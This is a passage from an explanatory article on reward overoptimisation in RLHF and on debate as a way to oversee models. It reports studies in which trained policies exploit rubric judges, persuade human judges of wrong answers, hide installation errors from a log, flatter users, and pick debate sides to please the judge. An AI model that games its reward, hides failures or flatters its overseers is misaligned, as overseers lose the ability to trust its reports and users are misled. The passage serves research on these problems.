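where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. More comparisons therefore don't help if the policy has to stay very close to the starting model, and moving further away doesn't help if there are too few comparisons. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(ln *M*) fitted the results well, though ln *M* fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. If the formula held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 40%. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted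 sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the formula may not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

### Written principles and rubrics

A reward can also be learned from comparisons made by a language model. In some forms of RLAIF, people write principles, sometimes called a constitution, and the model uses them to judge answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe early work on qualities such as harmlessness in which people supplied only a written text and a model produced the comparisons. Changing a principle takes much less work than collecting new human comparisons, but the result depends on how the model interprets it.

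A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer explains when to call an ambulance. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets the first and last, the reward is 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

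Rubrics make the goal easier to inspect, but policies learn to exploit them too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

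In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated which errors such policies exploit. At regular points in training, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and measured what share of them three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

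A more accurate judge cannot correct for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the policy was trained with the better judge, strong models grading with the rubric preferred its answers, but those grading without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, concise and relevant.

### Warning signs and remedies

Overoptimisation does not show up in the learned reward. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the learned reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had stopped improving. Signs of overoptimisation are sometimes easier to see in the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones, and Yang and colleagues found that late in training their policy's answers all began to follow a template. Policies can also learn to flatter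 or mislead, which is harder to notice.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking happens when training increases the bias instead of the quality. A remedy can therefore limit how hard the policy optimises the score, reduce the bias, or make the bias harder to exploit.

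The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but this requires knowing when quality has peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a test for this peak that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

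Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds should add *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds on small language models, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Training the reward model on comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the supervised model was safer, because policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

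Researchers also try to make the reward itself harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including combining reward models, and proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. But methods that optimize for the worst case when the reward is uncertain can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak true reward than ordinary PPO.

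Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. With about half of the criteria dropped, scores on science questions fell 16.4 points from their peak instead of 21.5.

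A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test does not always produce a better policy, although using a more accurate judge helped Mahmoud and colleagues. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge to choose the better of two stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, and a larger model rated the policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy.

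In one comparison using 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a peak Elo rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the gap, and a limited follow-up that used a different model to rate the policies was inconclusive. But two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different answers, and a policy in training will produce more of the answers that its own judge overrates.

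### Where preference training stands now

Developers can now choose a different source of reward for each kind of task. Mahmoud and colleagues describe RLVR as highly effective in mathematics and coding, and rubrics as the recent approach for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, call training on rubrics a standard method for tasks with no checkable answer.

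These sources can also be combined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one system that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can also penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a program comparing only final answers would accept.

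Comparisons remain useful where people can recognise good work but would struggle to list what makes it good. Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing for their experiments partly because no program can check it. Wolf and colleagues say that repeated rounds of preference collection and training are widespread in industry. But these studies do not measure how much human comparisons contribute to any commercial model relative to other sources of reward.

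## When people cannot judge the work

A policy can overoptimise a learned reward even if every human comparison behind it was correct. When a task is hard to judge, many of the comparisons are also wrong, and a better reward model only reproduces those mistakes more accurately. The damage they do depends on whether they are random.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose attentive judges pick the better of two answers 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If the judges get tired and decide half their comparisons by coin toss, they pick the better answer only 70% of the time, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The better answer still has the higher reward, so training moves the policy in the right direction.

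Now suppose that one answer contains a flaw that most judges overlook, and 60% of the judges prefer that answer. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is smaller than the gap the tired judges produced, but it wrongly favours the flawed answer.

Collecting more verdicts helps only with the tired judges. If 11 of them vote independently, the majority picks the better answer 92% of the time, and with 101 it almost always does. Among the judges who tend to overlook the flaw, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 votes and about 2% of the time with 101.

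Training then amplifies the error. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1. The best policy under the learned reward raises the judges' odds to the power 1/β. Odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the flawed answer become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the flawed answer 98% of the time, up from 50%.

Agreement between judges does not reveal the problem, because two judges will agree about this pair 52% of the time whether 60% of judges prefer the flawed answer or 60% prefer the better one. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs ground truth or has to change something about the judging and see whether the verdicts change.

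### Where systematic errors come from

Different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) mention common misconceptions and the incentive to cut corners when an employer pays per example. They also note that a confident tone can win approval for a wrong answer. The table lists five sources of shared error and a way to check for each.

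| Source of error | What goes wrong | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | The judge does not know enough to recognise the flaw | Experts reverse the verdicts, but giving the original judges more time changes little |
| Too little time | The judge could find the flaw but has to stop early | The same judges reverse their verdicts when they have longer, mostly on long outputs |
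| Unseen actions | The judge never sees the step that went wrong | Verdicts change when judges see the full log or a second camera angle |
| Polish | The judge mistakes fluency, length or confidence for quality | Verdicts change when someone rewrites the same content plainly |
| Agreement with the judge | The judge prefers answers that match their own opinion | Judges with opposite opinions pick opposite answers to a question that has one correct answer |

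These checks require a second round of judging, and they can expose an error only if the change removes it. If the experts also overlook the flaw, their verdicts will match the original ones.

### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. It compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

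The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the program. On both tasks, judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

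For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. The other was trained on users' comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

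| | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, judges of the reading task did worse than they would have by guessing, which random error alone could not cause. The judges had not become careless either. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less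 often.

The judges' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF the inventions were more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. On the programming task, faulty programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while some written after RLHF passed all of the judge's tests. Those programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

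Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect came from faults in the training set-up. On the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage. The policy saw only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 87% of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o. Without that information, a policy can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models each favoured one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

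The researchers then gave the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but it does not fully explain the original reward hacking.

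Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that a length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they suspect that a limit on program length encouraged dense code. They say the original researchers regard the missing information as a deliberate part of the design, since real judges can't read everything either.

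The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence that people can be misled when the reward does not depend on the facts. Judges who could consult the passage accepted more wrong answers from a model whose reward had never depended on that passage. The programming result has had less scrutiny and may prove more reliable.

### What the judge cannot see

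*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches when the policy observes everything but the judge does not. It assumes that the judge considers everything that might have happened, given what is visible, averages the true rewards of those possibilities, and compares outputs by these averages using the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy therefore learns to maximise how good its work looks to the judge.

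In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package of software for programming graphics cards. The judge sees only a log. The assistant can attempt the second installation normally, which records any error, or add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or hid a failure. Suppose the judge thinks these are equally likely, and that hiding a failure is worth 1 point less than admitting it:

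| What happened after the drivers were installed | True reward | What the log contains about CUDA | How it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed successfully | 11 | A success message | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | −4 | An error message | −4 |
| Installation failed and the assistant hid the error | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| The assistant never tried | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that reports its errors earns 3.5 on average. One that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, because a silent log might mean that the assistant never tried, which is better than a failure. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors.

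A more suspicious judge would prevent this. If a hidden failure carries an extra penalty of *r*, hiding no longer has an advantage once the judge puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure above 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% in this example. Lang and colleagues trained policies in a small simulation of this task, and the behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

But suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library, and the ordinary log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. The judge would rather not read a long log. But if the judge too readily assumes that an empty log means the assistant skipped the installation, RLHF teaches the assistant to print the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to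 discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the judge overestimate its work by more than the truly best policy would, and so appears to do better. In overjustification, the policy gives up some real reward so that the judge underestimates it less. They proved that one or both must occur whenever RLHF and the true goal favour different policies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same situation always looks the same to the judge. It also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same verdicts. It doesn't predict how often RLHF and the true goal will favour different policies in practice.

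If researchers knew exactly what judges saw and believed, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, there was too little information in the verdicts to tell how bad hiding an error was, so more data would not have helped. Real judges' beliefs are also much harder to describe than those of a simulated judge looking at a log with four possible messages.

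### Flattery

A policy can also win approval by agreeing with its judge, which researchers call *sycophancy*. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, but the study's test of whether a model could mislead people used one explicitly instructed to deceive them. Casper and colleagues noted the same year that models flatter people even before RLHF, and that RLHF can sometimes make this worse. They considered it unclear how much of the problem RLHF caused.

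OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a prominent case. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Averaging ratings from so many people would remove much of the random error, but not the bias from a shared liking for praise.

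OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". But the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style, and its offline evaluations did not reveal the flattery. Users responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different people, and this persuaded OpenAI to release the model. Like the new reward, the A/B tests relied on users' approval, so they were likely to repeat its errors.

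This doesn't establish that hired judges would have rewarded the same behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in practice, but point out that such training differs from training on annotators' verdicts. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, while annotators usually have written instructions and less reason to care whether an answer is flattering.

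In a later experiment for *Machine Bullshit* (2025), people talked to an AI assistant and then made choices in a marketplace task. The paper estimates how much each of four kinds of misleading language reduced the value of those choices. Before RLHF, unverified claims were about as harmful as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, weasel words became less misleading, and the effect of empty rhetoric did not change significantly. These results concern salesmanship more than flattery, but they suggest that checking each statement for accuracy would miss an important part of the problem, because every statement in a paltering answer can be true.

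### Are these problems fundamental to RLHF?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into two groups. They call a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Their tractable problems include mistakes due to limited time, judges who see only part of what they are judging, and judges with harmful biases that a model can pander to. They consider it fundamental that people evaluate difficult tasks poorly and that models can mislead people. In a footnote, they describe the distinction as soft.

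The best evidence Casper and colleagues cite on difficult tasks comes from Saunders and colleagues, who asked people to find errors in a model's summaries of short texts. Even with unlimited time, people missed more than half of the critical errors. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which people overlooked security flaws that a coding assistant had introduced.

Partial observation may be harder to solve than this classification suggests. OpenAI could help people judge the robot hand by drawing lines on the picture, but an agent's log may contain thousands of lines. Even if judges can see the whole log, nobody will have time to read all of it for every comparison. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who lacks time or attention can effectively miss part of the output.

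A reward learned from approval will favour any output that people approve of more than it deserves, so the argument about misleading people is sound. But how much this matters on a particular task has to be tested. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences led to much more accurate answers once it could see the passage.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured the incentive to be truthful more directly. They compared the scores a model would get for arguing for the correct answer and for a wrong one. In their simplified version of RLHF, the judge read one argument and then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. This gave the model no more incentive to be truthful than if the judge had ignored the argument and relied on its own opinion. The test used only 100 school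 mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini.

Whether the difficulty of judging is fundamental to RLHF also depends on how RLHF is defined. Casper and colleagues define it by three stages: feedback, reward model and policy training. A method can keep all three stages, and so still count as RLHF, even if a second model points out a flaw before the person chooses between two answers. Debate can fit the definition too if a reward model learns to predict verdicts on debates, as Irving and colleagues suggested. The limitation is therefore easier to defend as a claim about people who judge without help. People who get help can still be misled, because the helper may also be misleading.

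### Experts, more time and the ease of checking

Hiring better judges and paying them for longer works when the difficulty is lack of time. The correct answers in QuALITY came from people with no time limit, so a patient reader could often have avoided the mistakes that judges made in three minutes. The summaries studied by Saunders and colleagues show that more time is not always enough.

Careful judging is also expensive. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a verdict on a program. At that rate, 5,000 verdicts would cost up to $45,000, while Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for 5,000 comparisons of video clips. The students were still wrong about 31% of the time on programs the model wrote before RLHF. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on the 2017 method, argued in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that expert judging cannot keep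 up indefinitely, because at some point there will be no better experts to hire.

Leike is more hopeful about another reply, that checking work is generally easier than doing it. If this remains true as models improve, people could supervise models somewhat more capable than themselves, and even more capable ones with help from AI.

How easy an answer is to check depends on how the model has learned to write it. Leike described an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on, even though the problems were no harder. The researchers reversed this by also training the model to write solutions that a small checking model would accept, but it then performed much worse than it otherwise could have.

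A policy might also learn the right goal from judges who make mistakes, if it generalises from the tasks they judge well. To test this, researchers at OpenAI trained large models on labels from smaller ones. The large models did better than the smaller ones on ordinary language tasks, but only slightly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models become more capable than their judges, though he cautioned that people's mistakes differ from those of small models.

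None of these studies measures how much of the work that AI systems now do is hard to judge. Leike thought in 2024 that people could usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good. That is weaker evidence about agents, which take many actions before producing a result. He wanted judges to answer, among other questions, whether an agent had harmed anyone at any point in a long series of actions. The final result may show no sign of the harm, so a judge who reads only that result is in the same position as the person looking at the installation log.

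## How a debate is set up and scored

Debate gives a second model a reason to point out what the judge would otherwise miss. Irving and colleagues set out these rules in 2018 for a system that answers questions:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
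5. Training pushes each debater to win as often as possible, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

The judge also needs an instruction, such as to choose the debater that made the most useful true statement.

In their example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't say anything else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

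The judge might have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, each time without knowing something important. The debate therefore continues until one debater gives up, even if the judge feels sure before then.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full case for Bali is a tree of possible arguments. If each debater could choose among ten statements at each turn, four turns would allow 10,000 different debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

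*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes another path through the same tree. Alice says that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but Bob points out that it is January, so Alice loses this debate too. If she is good at predicting which arguments will win, she raises the passport problem instead because it is her best chance of winning. When her best objection fails, the judge has evidence that the weaker ones would also have failed. Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two strong players finish a game.

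This reasoning depends on how well the debaters argue. If Alice overlooks her best objection, Bob's win is weak evidence for Bali. The reasoning also requires a rule against changing the subject. If Alice answers Bob's point about Bali by proposing Hawaii, she has abandoned Alaska and should lose.

The judge must also accept that one refuted point can decide the debate. Speakers in debating competitions lose marks for leaving an opponent's arguments unanswered, but here a debater can ignore every argument except the weakest and win by refuting that one. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural, especially if the loser had also made a moving point that nobody answered. The rule is harder to apply when a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, each easy to attack. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack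 it only if that confidence is too high.

After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give the user its opening answer. During training, an answer lost if a good objection defeated it, so the policy learned to open with answers that survive objections. The arguments were needed only to produce the reward. A developer can still have the model simulate a debate before it answers, which takes more computing. For an agent that takes actions, training needs one debate per action, but the trained agent can act without debating.

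### The central claim

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test separately for each kind of question and judge.

If the claim is true, the researchers hope that honesty will be the best strategy at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can win more often by changing only its own. Suppose a lie wins 30% of debates against the best refutation, while a true answer wins at least half against any opponent. A debater that lies can then do better by telling the truth, so two liars are not at equilibrium. Two honest debaters will often agree, so ties are likely to be common, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

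Two more hopes concern training. The first is that self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself, will get close to an equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle instead. Once both debaters become honest, they no longer encounter lies and forget how to expose them, so one debater starts lying and wins for a while. The second hope is that debaters will end up about as capable as models trained without any safety method, since developers might otherwise not use debate.

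*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the original paper neither formalises nor analyses this game. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is more explicit about what a developer would have to defend before relying on the method, namely that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that, at any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated fraction of cases.

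In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models were more persuasive when they had to argue for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. The paper calls this weak evidence that the best play in a debate produces the truth.

A model that argues for a wrong answer may "believe" it, in which case it isn't lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's beliefs affect its arguments, using moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. The study treated a model's answer as a belief if it stayed the same when the question was reworded, which left 145 questions. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, but when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went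 against the debater's beliefs as higher in quality.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To estimate how much a debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues borrow from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
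- NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A large sudoku may take very long to solve, but checking a completed grid is easy.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP, and almost certainly much more.

They then replace the human judge with a quick program, *H*, which answers yes or no. What this judge can decide depends on what the debaters may show it:

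| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H* says yes | P | Imitating human answers |
| The question and one statement by Alice | Some statement makes *H* say yes | NP | Reinforcement learning with one model |
| A statement by Alice and a reply by Bob | Alice has a statement that makes *H* say yes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P, one level above NP | A game with two turns |
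| A long exchange of statements | Alice has a winning strategy for the whole exchange | PSPACE | Debate |

RLHF without help for the judge belongs in the second row. In a debate, one player tries to make a fast program output yes and the other tries to make it output no. The last row follows from a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a game, with a number of turns that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question.

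Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose a proposer claims there are 19. The judge asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. The critic picks a false one, and the proposer has to split that half in turn:

| Halving | Range in dispute | Proposer's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half the critic picks |
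|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 5 | 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

After six halvings, the proposer is committed to saying that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so the critic wins. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. If the proposer had said 18 and counted each half correctly, the critic would have had no false count to pick.

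Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a judge could settle a dispute about the primes up to about a trillion in 40 halvings. The same method works for a long simulation. The debaters disagree about the final state, then about the state halfway through, and so on until they disagree about a single step. But Irving and colleagues note that this fails if the simulation contains chance events, because a dishonest debater could choose a series of events that are each plausible but together almost impossible.

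Later work reduced how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) used cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The debaters can also apply this to the judge's own reasoning. In the prime debate, the proposer would write out the judge's additions and final check, and the critic would point to the faulty line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any problem a debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

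Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The proofs allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and no practical learning algorithm could solve every problem in PSPACE. The judge in the proofs is limited but, unlike a person, never makes a mistake. They conclude from the theory that a judge's limits need not restrict what a model can learn, so the only limits would be the model's own capacity and the quality of its training.

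The prime debate shows how much debate depends on the debaters' abilities. A critic who could not count primes would have to guess which half contained the error, and would have a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 57. With 40 halvings, the chance would be about one in a trillion. Researchers have since designed protocols for cases in which neither debater can locate the flaw in an argument, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls the obfuscated argument problem.

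### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels, then kept it fixed. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announced their digits and then took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge, one at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits looked more likely.

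Each player chose its pixels with a search algorithm rather than a trained model. The algorithm simulated 10,000 continuations before every move and could use the judge's scores, so the experiment approximates very strong play.

| | Random pixels | Debate in which the liar can change its claim | Debate in which both players commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
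| Four pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the middle column, the liar could change its target during the game and won if the judge favoured any wrong digit. Committing to a digit in advance therefore added 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. With four pixels, most of the improvement over random pixels came from this rule.

Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten did not inflate the results in the last column, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the liar's best result. On any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine rivals only if it would also be the judge's first choice out of ten. Commitment helped because the honest player knew which lie it faced. If the liar had claimed an 8, for example, the honest player could reveal the pixels that fit an 8 worst.

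The judge did better with three pixels chosen to inform it and three chosen to mislead it than with six random ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that this is because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the true digit than for a false one. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, possibly because players could reveal only non-black pixels. Black pixels in the right places would have proved that a digit was not an 8.

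The players could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel contained, a guarantee that debates in words lack. The researchers also built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The players may say anything, but each can reveal one real pixel. Suppose Alice says a small patch is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the patch, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it. The honest player usually won in informal games. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that this may be partly because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, a difficulty an AI might not have. It adds that no debate can settle the result of a coin toss if the judge cannot check anything about the coin.

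### One answer or two, and who picks the sides

Letting both debaters propose an answer helps when the question is which option is best. Nobody can tell from the answer "Alaska" alone whether a better destination exists, but a debater who knows of one can name it.

In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used one proposer and one critic. This setup suits questions with a right or wrong answer, because the critic can point out an error without solving the problem. But the critic gets more reward for attacking a correct solution than for accepting it. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely conceded by late in training, because the reward overrode the instruction. Showing the judge two solutions without a critic was not a good substitute. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the policy learned to exploit this faster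 than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

Researchers also have to decide whether debaters choose their own sides. Irving and colleagues intended them to choose, so that training would not require any model to defend a falsehood. But for experiments, they recommend making one debater lie, because a debate between two honest debaters can't test whether honesty beats lying.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both assigned sides and what they call open debate. Assigning sides let them measure how well a judge identifies the correct answer when each answer has an advocate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given by itself. This tests whether the judge would reward the model's own mistakes, which is closer to what happens in training.

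Models that can choose their side in a debate don't necessarily choose the one they agree with. Carro and colleagues told each model that the judge's opinions conflicted with the model's own, then asked it to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge.

### Turns, length and the last word

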